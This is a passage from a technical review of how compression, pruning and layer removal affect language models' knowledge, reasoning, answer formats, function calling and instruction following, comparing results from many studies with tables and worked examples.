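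Default answers that happen to be correct could change which facts look more fragile. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers 10% of questions about obscure subjects correctly, with 6 points from knowledge and 4 from lucky defaults. Compression destroys half the knowledge but leaves the defaults alone, so accuracy falls to 7%, or 70% of its original level. For famous subjects, the model starts at 40%, all from knowledge, and loses two fifths of it, so accuracy falls to 24%, or 60% of its original level. The famous facts look more fragile, although the model lost a larger share of its knowledge about the obscure subjects.

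Wang and Bagci proposed lucky defaults as an explanation but didn't test this on Wu and colleagues' data. Until somebody does, it is safer to say that rare answers fail early than that obscure subjects do.

An older study of image classifiers, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019), supports the claim about rarity. According to Wang and Bagci's summary, compressed classifiers first lost the ability to label rare and atypical examples. The tendency is therefore not limited to language or to models that write their answers.

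### The comparison with semantic dementia

Wang and Bagci see a parallel with semantic dementia, a brain disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of words and things. Patients tend to keep familiar knowledge longer than rare knowledge. In work published in 1991 and 2004, researchers reproduced such patterns by damaging artificial networks of 100 to 300 units. The new experiment produced the same patterns in networks with billions of weights, under both random damage and ordinary compression.

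The parallel concerns which knowledge disappears and in what order. As Wang and Bagci say, it isn't evidence that brains and language models store knowledge in the same way. They examined no patients and relied on published clinical findings. Their evidence about frequency comes from only two tasks, both with words as answers.

When damage is concentrated in one place, its effects can depend on where it is. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed portions of particular weight matrices to imitate aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke. The resulting deficits varied with the part they zeroed. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that handles both pictures and text. Different lesions led to different kinds of naming error, and some lesions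 reproduced the full error profiles of individual stroke survivors. However, the model substituted a similar-sounding word for the right one much less often than the patients who make that error most.

A control in Wang and Bagci's experiment also suggests that location matters. They removed a run of consecutive layers near the end of the model, instead of removing layers at random as in the main experiment. Only three models yielded enough data, and the test required five. In two of them, the order in which tasks failed had a correlation of about 0.53 with the order under noise, compared with about 0.87 among the random types of damage. In the third, Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was −0.04. The shared order probably applies to damage spread through the whole network, and shouldn't be assumed for damage in one region.

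### The same texts break under different quantizers

*Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, by another group (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compares rounding methods by the texts on which they harm a model's predictions most. The researchers took four models of 7 to 70 billion weights and rounded them to 3 or 4 bits, using methods that included GPTQ and AWQ. For each of 10,000 web documents, they measured how much rounding lowered the probability the model assigned to the text.

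The methods mostly failed on the same documents. Across 50 pairs of methods, the average correlation between their errors was 0.82. Chang and colleagues also listed the worst-affected tenth of documents for each method. When they compared two lists, on average 51% of the documents that were on at least one list were on both, compared with about 5% expected for unrelated lists. Qwen2.5-7B was again less regular than the other models, with an average correlation of 0.66.

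In the undamaged model, texts that later had large rounding errors tended to have smaller numbers in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Larger inputs would normally magnify errors in the weights, but a normalization step before each MLP block first rescales a token's list of numbers to a standard size. It then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which is often smallest for the entries that tend to be huge.

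If the learned factor is 0.1 for the first entry and 1 for the rest, the lists (10, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 1) become roughly (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.15, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76) after rescaling and multiplying. The second list started out much smaller overall but is now more than three times as large as the first. The MLP block multiplies it by weights that contain rounding errors, so the errors in the result are larger too, and they accumulate over the layers.

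Chang and colleagues tested this by repairing parts of Mistral's 12-billion-weight model after 3-bit AWQ quantization had raised its perplexity on the worst-affected texts from 5.60 to 8.67. Restoring the last seven layers' weights to 16 bits lowered perplexity only to 8.05, because the inputs to those layers were already wrong. Replacing the outputs of the MLP blocks in the upper half of the model with those of the undamaged model lowered it to 6.05.

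This agrees with Wang and Bagci's view that the undamaged model largely determines what fails first, but the evidence is narrower. All the damage was quantization, and the probability of a web page is a very different measure from the ability to answer a question. The results on rarity also differ. Under 3-bit AWQ, the average error was 0.14 on texts that the undamaged 70-billion-weight Llama model found hard to predict and 0.67 on texts that it found easy. On factual questions, Chang and colleagues usually found smaller drops for obscure subjects, as Wu and colleagues did. They too grouped questions by subject, and they measured drops in percentage points, so a group that started with low accuracy had fewer points to lose.

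### Forecasting what compression will remove

If fragility depends mainly on the task, we should be able to measure it once and use it to predict the effects of compression later. Wang and Bagci first measured each task's fragility with random damage. They then tested a compressed copy on four tasks (WinoGrande, OpenBookQA, PIQA and copying a word) to estimate the strength of the damage, and used the formula to predict its accuracy on the other twelve.

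Suppose that the four tasks imply a strength of 0.5, and that another task has four options, an undamaged accuracy of 85% and a fragility of 1.5. It scored 60 points above chance before the damage, and exp(−0.75), or 47%, of that margin should remain. The predicted accuracy is therefore 25 + 28 = 53%. If every task were assumed to have a fragility of 1, the prediction would be 61%.

The table gives the typical error of Wang and Bagci's forecasts, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points of accuracy. Each range covers the three compression methods.

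| Basis of the forecast | Median error |
|---|---|
| The model's own fragilities under random damage | 0.110–0.118 |
| Fragilities averaged over other model families | 0.117–0.125 |
| The undamaged model's margins, plus format effects from other models | 0.133–0.142 |
| Format effects alone | 0.171–0.175 |
| The undamaged model's accuracy | 0.185–0.205 |
| The same decline for every task | 0.200–0.213 |

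Fragility values measured on other model families worked nearly as well as those measured on the model itself, which is good evidence that fragility depends mostly on the task and the format. An engineer could use published values instead of damaging a new model to measure its own.

An error of 11 or 12 points is still large. It missed the preregistered target of 10 points, although two runs of the same random damage at the same dose also typically differ by 11.7 points. The forecast can suggest which abilities to check first, but it can't replace checking them. It is also less certain for light compression, the kind most people use. Where models kept at least 85% of their ability, the predicted and actual orders of loss correlated at 0.55 to 0.65.

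The method needs questions with known answers, and Wang and Bagci found no good substitute. They tried to predict how much accuracy a model had lost from its perplexity, KL divergence and formatting errors, fitting the relationship on seven models and testing it on an eighth. Perplexity and KL divergence did worse than assuming the average drop every time, and formatting errors explained only 38% of the variation. A damaged model's confidence isn't a reliable warning either. It fell more slowly than accuracy in their experiment, and Wu and colleagues found that compressed models often remained confident when they got wrong a question they had answered correctly before compression.

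### Where the shared order broke down

Wang and Bagci predicted that each compression method would affect abilities in a similar order across models. This prediction failed most clearly for GPTQ, where the median correlation between models was only 0.095, close to no relationship, compared with 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT.

This result is hard to reconcile with the others. GPTQ's order agreed with each model's own order under random damage, and those orders agreed between models, so GPTQ's orders should also have agreed between models to some extent. But agreement can weaken at each step of such a chain, and the data covered only six pairs of models and three or four GPTQ settings per model. In a separate trial, 2-bit quantization followed the random order closely in most models but poorly in Qwen2.5-7B, where the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.42. Quantization may depend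 more than pruning does on the peculiarities of a model's weights. Fragilities measured in other families still predicted accuracy under GPTQ better than a uniform decline did, with a median error of 0.117 compared with 0.209, but much of that advantage came from the answer formats, so it is weak evidence about the order of the tasks.

The other important inconsistency in the order involved tasks that need long answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models on maths problems with written reasoning, programming, following detailed instructions, and function calling, in which the model writes a command for another program to run. They ranked each task among all the measures for its model, first under noise and then under Wanda. The test required at least 75% of the 16 combinations of task and model to stay within 25 percentile points of their position under noise, but only ten (62.5%) did. Written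 maths was more fragile under Wanda than under noise in three of the four models. Only following detailed instructions stayed near the robust end of the rankings throughout.

The failure limits the result's practical use, because much of what people now ask of models is long-form work such as programming. An engineer who knows how well a model's written maths holds up under noise, relative to its other abilities, can't safely assume the same ranking under pruning.

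Wang and Bagci also didn't test refusal, fairness, truthfulness or a model's grasp of its own situation, so the shared order can't be extended to them. Unlike the tasks they tested, which have a right answer, refusal has no single right wording, and a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still answering everything else well.

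## Does a damaged model lose knowledge or reasoning first?

Whether knowledge or reasoning fails first depends on how a study tests them. As damage increases, a model loses the ability to recall rare facts from memory and do long calculations early on. It can still pick facts from a list, and do short tasks with all the necessary information in the prompt, for much longer. Studies have reached opposite conclusions partly because they use "knowledge" and "reasoning" to label different tests.

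### Opposite findings

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned six models of up to 33 billion weights, mainly with SparseGPT, to find out whether pruning does more harm to facts stored in the weights or to the use of information in the prompt. For each test, they recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy across four of the models fell by 5% of its original value.

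The models could lose 30–40% of their weights and still answer trivia questions from memory. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, they could lose 50–60%. In a stricter version, the passage gave a made-up answer, so memory was no help, and the models could lose 70%. They could also lose 60–70% and still infer a rule from 32 labelled examples and apply it to a new case.

Separately trained models of different sizes showed the same pattern. Accuracy on trivia answered from memory fell by more than 5% between a 30-billion-weight model and a 13-billion-weight model from the same family. With a passage in the prompt, even the 6.7-billion-weight model lost no more than 5%. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of weights needed to store facts is proportional to the number of facts, while a small set of weights is enough for learning from examples in any prompt.

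The UniComp study by von Rad and colleagues instead suggests that reasoning goes first. It compares seven compression methods, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each benchmark, they divided the compressed model's score by the original's, then averaged these ratios within each ability. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and ARC measured knowledge, while GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) measured reasoning. Llama kept 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score after Wanda removed half its weights. The 4-bit copies kept over 99% of their knowledge score, but 87% of their reasoning score with AWQ and 81% with GPTQ.

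The disagreement is older than UniComp. *KMIR* (2022), a benchmark for an earlier generation of language models, reported that compression preserves knowledge and hurts reasoning. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) supports the opposite view. It reports that GPT-2 models trained on sequences of numbers forgot random sequences far faster than patterned ones as their weights were rounded more coarsely.

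### Guessing, writing and rarity

UniComp does not correct its ratios for guessing. Llama's MMLU score fell from 61.4% to 40.6% under Wanda, which counts as keeping 66%. Random guessing would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores leaves 15.6 of the original 36.4 points, or 43%. On GSM8K, where guessing scores nothing, the model kept 25%. The correction narrows the gap between the two tests from 41 percentage points to 18.

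GPQA-Diamond distorts the average in the other direction. Llama's score on it fell from 33.3% to 23.3%, which counts as 70% retention in the reasoning average, even though 23.3% is below chance on four-option questions. On MATH-500, as on GSM8K, Llama kept only 25% of its original score.

Correcting for chance nearly removes the contrast for Qwen. After Wanda pruning, the model kept 90% of its above-chance score on MMLU and 87% on GSM8K, so exam facts and short word problems were about equally fragile. MATH-500 was the only test on which it kept much less, at 56%.

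Guessing can't explain the 4-bit results, though. GPTQ left Llama's MMLU score almost unchanged but lowered its MATH-500 score from 30.2% to 19.8%. Test format could still explain the difference, because the model chooses an answer on MMLU but has to write one on MATH-500. Von Rad and colleagues think the multiple-choice format probably explains why GPQA-Diamond held up better than the other two reasoning tests.

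They also suspect that developers have tuned compression methods to the wrong target, because they usually check them on tests like MMLU. The choice of calibration text matters too, at least in pruning. Calibrating SparseGPT on maths and science questions instead of general web pages raised the pruned Llama's GSM8K score from 36.9% to 55%, with no loss of knowledge. The same change did not significantly benefit quantized models.

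Jin and colleagues' comparison has the opposite bias, making recall look more fragile. Their trivia questions required an exact written answer, such as who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, and rare answers fail earlier than common ones. Their tests of information in the prompt needed only a word or a label, with no intermediate steps. The 5% limit is also lenient on a test with two labels, where guessing earns 50%. A model that drops from 70% to 66.5% stays within the limit but loses more than a sixth of its score above chance. The passage tests don't have that weakness, and they also outlasted recall, so recall does seem to fail before the use of information in the prompt, but the comparison didn't test long reasoning.

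### Recall and reasoning in one model

A better comparison would prune one model in steps and make it write its answers to both kinds of question. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) come close in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and pruned two of them in steps with SparseGPT. The larger of the two was a 70-billion-weight Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

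MuSiQue questions require the model to recall and connect several facts. The F1 score used here measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard competition math problems. FOLIO tests formal logic, and Temporal Sequences consists of puzzles about who was where and when.

| Weights removed | MuSiQue (F1) | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
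|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.8 | 63.3% | 78.8% | 100% |
| 30% | 21.4 | 63.3% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 13.8 | 56.7% | 73.9% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 12.8 | 26.7% | 70.9% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 6.4 | 0% | 65.0% | 95.6% |
| 70% | 2.2 | 0% | 49.8% | 15.6% |

Written recall broke between 30% and 40%, hard maths between 40% and 50%, and the easier reasoning after 60%. Whether the same model lost knowledge or reasoning first therefore depends on which tests are compared. Reasoning tasks differ more from one another than hard maths differs from recall.

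The evidence is weak in places. Each row is a single run, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. MuSiQue tests some reasoning as well as memory, and FOLIO and Temporal Sequences have few possible answers, which makes correct guesses more likely. Results from the smaller model, a 32-billion-weight Qwen, can't show whether knowledge or reasoning fails first because its MuSiQue score started at only 9.4.

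Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge depends on the number of weights more than reasoning does, and they recommend quantization over pruning when a task needs stored facts. But coarse rounding can also harm recall more than hard maths, even though it keeps every weight. In their tests, the 70-billion-weight model quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ kept 55% of its score on MuSiQue, which tests recall, and 71% of its score on AIME, a maths benchmark.

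### How small errors add up

A long solution can fail because of one bad step, so damage that makes each step slightly less reliable can make the whole solution much less reliable. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. For a 20-step solution, if damage lowers p from 0.99 to 0.97, the probability of getting every step right falls from about 0.82 to 0.54.

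| Steps | Success at p = 0.99 | Success at p = 0.97 | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% |
| 15 | 86% | 63% | 74% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 36% |

The model's score would barely drop on a one-step test but would collapse on a 50-step test, even though this damage leaves the model equally reliable at each step in both.

Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, found that quantizing Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights reduced accuracy more on problems that take more steps, as expected. They used AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits and SmoothQuant at 8 bits. Average accuracy fell by 7.2% of its original value on GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps, and by 15.2% on MATH, whose problems generally take 15 or more.

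However, the formula predicts the losses of individual models poorly. If GSM8K problems take five steps and MATH problems take 15, the share of accuracy kept on MATH should be the cube of the share kept on GSM8K. For 4-bit AWQ copies, that predicts a 37% loss on MATH for the 1-billion-weight Llama, but it lost 21%. The predicted loss for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen is 28%, but it lost 41%.

Steps aren't equally hard, and errors tend to occur at a few difficult ones, so a solution with many easy steps is less likely to fail than its length suggests. MATH also has harder steps than GSM8K, which increases the loss.

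Real models can also correct their own mistakes, which can soften the effect of damage. If the damage destroys this ability too, performance can fall more steeply. Suppose an undamaged model with a 1% error rate repairs half its mistakes. Its effective error rate is then 0.5%, and it succeeds on 78% of 50-step problems instead of 61%. A damaged model with a 3% error rate would succeed on 47% if it still repaired half its mistakes, but on only 22% if it could no longer repair any.

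### The first wrong step at 4 bits

Li and colleagues also looked for where each solution went wrong. They first trained all the models to set out their working in the same format. Five language models then marked the first faulty step in every failed solution and classified the mistake, and human annotators settled disagreements. The pipeline's labels matched the final human judgement on 97.2% of 9,908 failures.

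When the original models failed, about 60% of the first mistakes were conceptual, such as misunderstanding what the problem required. Wrong methods, miscalculations and faulty logic made up roughly 13% each. Li and colleagues found that wrong methods and miscalculations made up a larger share on problems that an original model had solved and its quantized copy had not. The first mistake tended to come early, and the rest of the solution built on it.

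This fits the idea that a rounded model keeps its overall approach but makes more mistakes carrying it out. But the comparison is biased, because the original models failed on problems that were too hard for them, where conceptual mistakes are likely, while the copies failed on problems the originals could solve. We would therefore expect the copies to make fewer conceptual mistakes whatever the rounding did. Counting only the first mistake also misses later logical errors, as Li and colleagues point out.

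At 4 bits, the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the model's size and the problems' difficulty. With AWQ, the 7-billion-weight Qwen lost 3.6% of its MATH accuracy and the 0.5-billion-weight one lost 67%. Llama-3.1-8B solved nine of 90 AIME problems before quantization, but only one after AWQ and five after GPTQ.

Li and colleagues report that a few minutes of training on 332 examples brought 4-bit models back towards their original accuracy. Each example paired a faulty solution with a correct continuation from the first wrong step. Across two models and three tests, training on these examples beat training on the same amount of randomly chosen maths by only 1.7 points.

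### Loops and unfinished reasoning at 2 bits

At 2 bits, the reasoning itself can fail. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) quantized two Qwen3 reasoning models with GPTQ and let them write up to about 32,000 tokens per problem.

| Test | 32B, 16-bit | 32B, 2-bit | 8B, 16-bit | 8B, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 95% | 93% | 93% | 76% |
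| WinoGrande | 88% | 78% | 81% | 52% |
| GSM8K | 96% | 93% | 96% | 53% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66% | 43% | 59% | 17% |
| MATH-500 | 93% | 65% | 92% | 17% |

The smaller model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. On GSM8K it finished its reasoning properly in only 27% of cases. Sometimes it began looping before it had found an answer, and sometimes it wrote an answer but kept rechecking and restating it. On tests where the reasoning became unstable but the model remained partly useful, the average output length rose from about 1,800 tokens to 12,200. The 2-bit copies were slower than the originals on those tests, even though they used fewer resources per token.

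WinoGrande helps separate the effect of a question's subject from the effect of the answer's format. It is a two-option test of common sense, and compressed models usually lose little accuracy on tests of this kind. Here the 8-billion-weight model reasoned in writing before choosing, and its accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing. It finished its reasoning in only 32% of cases. Having to write at length seems to make a compressed model more likely to fail, even on easy questions.

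On GPQA-Diamond, raising the output limit from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 made the original 32-billion-weight model more accurate. Its 2-bit copy wrote more, but its accuracy barely changed.

Alimaskina and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the 16-bit original wrote a short plan and the 2-bit copy worked through the problem. This raised the larger copy's MATH-500 score from 65.0% to 80.6%, so the copy could evidently do much of the maths when it had a plan to follow. Its WinoGrande score hardly changed, but it already finished its reasoning on that test almost every time. In the second, they checked the copy's output for repeated phrases. When they found a loop, they accepted an answer the copy had written before it, or else sent the problem back to the 16-bit original. The smaller model's MATH-500 score rose from 17.2% to 74.2%, but this gain overstates the 2-bit copy's ability because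 the original solved some of the problems.

### Why removing layers hurts reasoning most

Long reasoning is especially sensitive to missing layers. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. Qwen's MMLU score declined gradually, but its AIME 2024 score was near zero once a tenth of its layers were removed. With two or three layers missing, extra thinking tokens no longer helped much, and removing just one layer badly hurt s1.1-7B's performance.

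The pruned models got stuck much as the 2-bit ones did. One copy of s1.1-7B found the right prime number for a problem, then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility. Another reached a correct candidate answer, then rejected it. Wang and colleagues also found less self-reflection in the pruned models' reasoning. Here correction fails along with the reasoning steps, so errors accumulate faster than the simple formula predicts for a model that still corrects some of its mistakes.

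Pruned models also fail at sums that take a single token to answer, so accumulated errors aren't the whole explanation. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy substantially. In a longer problem, a pruned model set up the working correctly but then multiplied 32 by 6 to get 364. Removing certain layers also caused models to make errors with brackets in code, but their summaries of news articles mostly stayed good.

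A likely reason is that layers work in sequence. To answer (7 + 5) − 6 in one token, a model may need one layer to add before a later layer can subtract. If the layer that adds is missing, the later one receives the wrong input. Choosing a familiar fact from a list may need fewer dependent operations. This is still a hypothesis, because Shrestha and colleagues measured the wrong answers, not these intermediate results. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) supports part of it by showing that removing middle or deep layers from Qwen and Llama models sharply reduced GSM8K accuracy.

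UniComp compares two half-size versions of Llama-3.1-8B, called Minitron, which NVIDIA made and trained to imitate the original. One has fewer layers and the other has narrower layers. The two kept similar shares of the original's knowledge score, 92% and 95%. On GSM8K, where the original scored 76.8%, the version with fewer layers scored 30% and the narrower one 52%. The two models are about the same size, so the number of weights can't account for that difference.

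### What returns after retraining

Engineers normally retrain a model briefly after removing layers. In their main experiment, Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and trained the pruned model on answers written by the original. Llama recovered about 90% of its score on multiple-choice tests but 63% on tasks such as maths, coding and summarizing. The multiple-choice figure is inflated because it includes points from guessing.

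Training on GSM8K's practice problems did not restore pruned models to their original scores on the test. Pruned Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the original model. Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% originally, and Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. The Minitron model with fewer layers still did badly at one-token arithmetic after training on about 94 billion tokens following pruning. However, NVIDIA reports better results after further stages of post-training that the public version did not receive.

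In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) tracked several abilities separately. They removed an eighth to a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, then retrained the models on an even mix of tasks. The table shows the range of scores across the four models, each as a share of the original score and not corrected for guessing.

| Ability | After removal | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million tokens |
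|---|---|---|---|
| Calling functions | 0–5% | 54–97% | 62–98% |
| Valid structured output | 4–49% | 73–149% | 75–133% |
| Instruction following | 20–66% | 58–71% | 59–77% |
| Written maths (GSM8K) | 0–7% | 15–38% | 29–58% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 57–87% | 67–115% | 67–115% |

Function calling and maths both collapsed, but they recovered at different speeds. After pruning, Llama wrote a readable function call for 6% of the prompts and Qwen for none. Retraining on a million tokens restored most of the function-calling ability in three of the four models. Much of the damage was therefore probably to the form of the output. Maths recovered most slowly in every model, even though the retraining included GSM8K practice problems. The figures may overstate recovery on other tasks, because the training examples closely resembled the tests.

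The ratios in the knowledge row mean little for Llama and OLMo, because the unpruned models scored only 32% and 36% on MMLU, not far above chance. Qwen's result is clearer because it started at 58%. Its score above chance fell to 24% of the original after pruning, recovered to about 42% after a million tokens of training, and did not improve over the next 3.48 million, while its maths score was still rising, from 21% to 29% of the original. Further training can rebuild a procedure, but it can restore a lost fact only if the fact is in the training text or somewhere in the remaining weights.

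## How soon do instruction following and answer formats fail?

Exact answer formats fail early, often while a damaged model can still give the right answer. Following looser instructions, such as a word limit, has no fixed place in the order of failure. It was among the most robust tasks in one experiment but sometimes less robust than reasoning in another.

To follow an instruction, a model has to understand the request, find the right content and write it in the required form. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange labelled data, and the correct reply is `{"answer": "Canberra"}`. A reply about Australia's climate suggests that the model misunderstood the request. `{"answer": "Sydney"}` has the wrong content, and "The capital is Canberra" has the wrong form. Strict scoring gives all three replies zero, so a single score can hide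 which step failed.

### The same questions in four formats

Wang and Bagci asked the questions from their 16 tasks in four formats, changing only the final instruction. In the choosing format, the model only ranked the possible answers. In the other three, it wrote the answer alone, a JSON object containing the answer, or the answer twice, separated by a comma. JSON and double answers counted as correct only if they matched the template exactly, apart from spacing.

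Under random damage, the median fragility was 1.5 times as large for bare answers as for choosing, 2.5 times as large for JSON and 8 times as large for double answers. Under compression, the ratios were 1.4, 2.1 and 6.5. The table shows the chance-corrected scores that the formula gives for these ratios, at a dose where choosing keeps 90% of its score.

| Format | Correct reply | Score kept, random damage | Score kept, compression |
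|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | (nothing written) | 90% | 90% |
| Bare answer | Canberra | 85% | 86% |
| JSON | `{"answer": "Canberra"}` | 77% | 80% |
| Double answer | Canberra, Canberra | 43% | 50% |

The formats failed in this order in 25 of 26 combinations of model and random damage, and in 19 of 21 combinations of model and compression method. Format mattered at least as much as subject. Across all the damaged copies, models kept 42 percentage points more of their ability when choosing an answer than when writing double answers. The gap between the quarter of tasks with the largest answer margins and the quarter with the smallest was 33 points.

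### Right answers in broken templates

At intermediate damage, 83% of failed double answers broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. So about two thirds of these failures contained the right answer but broke the template.

In 54% of failures, the model kept the two-part layout but got at least one part wrong. An invented example is "Canberra, Australia", which names the right city but should repeat it in the second half. The 83% figure apparently includes many of these mismatched pairs as broken templates. In another 13% of failures, the model wrote the answer only once.

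When the same damaged models failed a question in the double format, they still gave the correct bare answer 69% of the time. The reverse happened in only 1–4% of cases.

When Wang and Bagci scored only the content of answers, double answers were 1.93 times as fragile as choosing, down from 8 times, and JSON was 1.64 times as fragile. Most of the extra fragility of double answers therefore came from the template. Bare answers were still 1.45 times as fragile as choosing, which suggests that producing an answer is harder for a damaged model than recognizing one. This smaller difference is less certain because it depends partly on how the scoring allows for guesses.

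### Why double answers fail before JSON

JSON has more fixed characters that the model must write exactly, so it ought to fail before the double answer, but it fails later. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations, all based on the undamaged model's confidence in the required output:

- The gap between the right token and its strongest rival at each decisive point wrongly predicted that JSON would be the most fragile format. It gave the correct order of formats in three of seven models.
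- Adding the task's answer margin to a measure of how far the format instruction raised the probability of the required output worked best. It gave the correct order in four of six models, which counted as a partial success.
- The gap between complete right and wrong answers, written out in each format, gave the correct order in two of eight models.
- The same comparison, limited to the first copy of the answer, gave the correct order in none of the eight.

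Repeating an answer may interfere with working it out. In an early trial, undamaged Mistral-7B gave the right content for only 25% of two-number additions when it had to write the sum twice. Models can also misread the instruction. Before the main experiment, they took "write the number twice" to mean repeating a number from the question, so Wang and Bagci reworded it. Another possible reason is that models see far more JSON than double answers in training, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

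*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) may help explain why counting template tokens predicts so little. It compared the next-token probabilities of quantized reasoning models with those of the originals. The differences were smallest at mathematical and formatting tokens, and among the largest at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", where the model was already uncertain. If JSON behaves similarly, most of its braces and quotation marks should survive the damage once the model has begun the object. The risk would be greater at the start, where the model could begin an ordinary sentence instead.

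A single wrong token at the start of a reply can determine the rest of it. If a template requires an opening brace, a model that begins with "The" has failed it, even if the sentence that follows is correct. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) separated the effect of one changed token from the effects of rounding errors before and after it. The changed token accounted for most of the difference in the text. More careful quantization methods reduced the effects of the rounding errors but didn't solve the problem of changed tokens.

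### Function calls and agents

Format errors matter most in function calling, because a program can't run a malformed call. Wang and Bagci tested four models under noise and Wanda pruning, using 200 single calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. Format failures made up 68% of the errors caused by damage, and 77% of those failures had the right function and arguments. About half of the errors caused by damage were therefore correct calls in the wrong format. Function calling was 2.3 times as fragile under strict scoring as under content-only scoring.

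Strict scoring is realistic here because a nearly correct command is of little use if it doesn't run. But these failures may be easier to repair than lost knowledge. Function calling recovered quickly when Dhoka and colleagues retrained their pruned models. Some serving software can also force a model to write valid JSON, although it can't ensure that the model calls the right function.

For agents, which are models that carry out a task through a long series of calls, small error rates add up as they do in long reasoning. If damage gives a hypothetical model a 2% chance of a format error on each call, it has only a 67% chance of making 20 calls without an error. If the software reports each error and lets the model retry once, with the same 2% chance of error, the chance that all 20 calls succeed rises to about 99%. But a damaged model may repeat its mistake, in which case retrying doesn't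 help.

An agent also has to finish its work and give a result. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights at 2.79 bits per weight, after training it to imitate the original. On 200 competition maths problems, 95% of its replies hit the length limit, compared with 27% of the original's, and 70% ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12%. Further training on the quantized model's own reasoning restored much of its control over reply length. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* found that in up to 52% of quantized models' failures, the model produced the correct answer and then abandoned it. Both papers tested reasoning rather than agent tasks, but an agent with the same fault could do the work without ever giving a result.

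### Instruction-following benchmarks

Instruction-following benchmarks contain requirements that are looser than a template but that a program can still check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. IFEval, which tests detailed instructions, stayed near the robust end of Wang and Bagci's rankings. It always fell between the 9th and 24th percentiles, counting from the most robust, so at least three quarters of the measures were more fragile.

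Von Rad and colleagues found larger losses on IFBench, a benchmark with less familiar constraints. Even under a lenient scoring rule, the original Llama-3.1-8B satisfied only 28% of the 300 prompts and the original Qwen-2.5-7B only 30%. The table shows the share of the original score that each compressed model kept, with no correction for guessing. Low-Rank Clone is a smaller model trained to imitate Qwen.

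| Model and method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda, half the weights removed | 84% | 40% | 73% |
| Llama, SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 86% | 48% | 88% |
| Llama, AWQ, 4 bits | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama, GPTQ, 4 bits | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| Llama, Minitron, fewer layers | 92% | 47% | 49% |
| Llama, Minitron, narrower layers | 95% | 61% | 45% |
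| Qwen, Wanda, half the weights removed | 90% | 79% | 84% |
| Qwen, SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 93% | 76% | 69% |
| Qwen, AWQ, 4 bits | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen, GPTQ, 4 bits | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 92% | 57% | 91% |

Instruction following ranked between knowledge and reasoning in six of eight pruned models, including four in which the researchers removed two of every four consecutive weights. The exceptions were the two SparseGPT models in the table, where it ranked first for Llama and last for Qwen.

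At 4 bits, AWQ left the instruction-following score unchanged in both models. With GPTQ, instruction following ranked between knowledge and reasoning for Llama and last for Qwen. The distilled models, which learned to imitate a larger one, varied most. Low-Rank Clone kept nearly as much instruction following as knowledge, while both Minitron models lost more than half. The public Minitron models lacked post-training, which may explain much of that loss.

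Many of these rankings are uncertain because the test is small. Llama satisfied 85 prompts before GPTQ and 76 after, and the 95% confidence interval for the share it kept is 66% to 113%. The loss in the Minitron model with fewer layers is much clearer, with an interval of 33% to 66%.

The knowledge scores also include lucky guesses. After correction for guessing, Llama kept 43% of its MMLU score under Wanda, well below the 73% it kept on IFBench. A model can also satisfy some constraints by accident, so the 73% may be somewhat too high. Even so, this result gives little reason to think that instruction following fails before exam knowledge.

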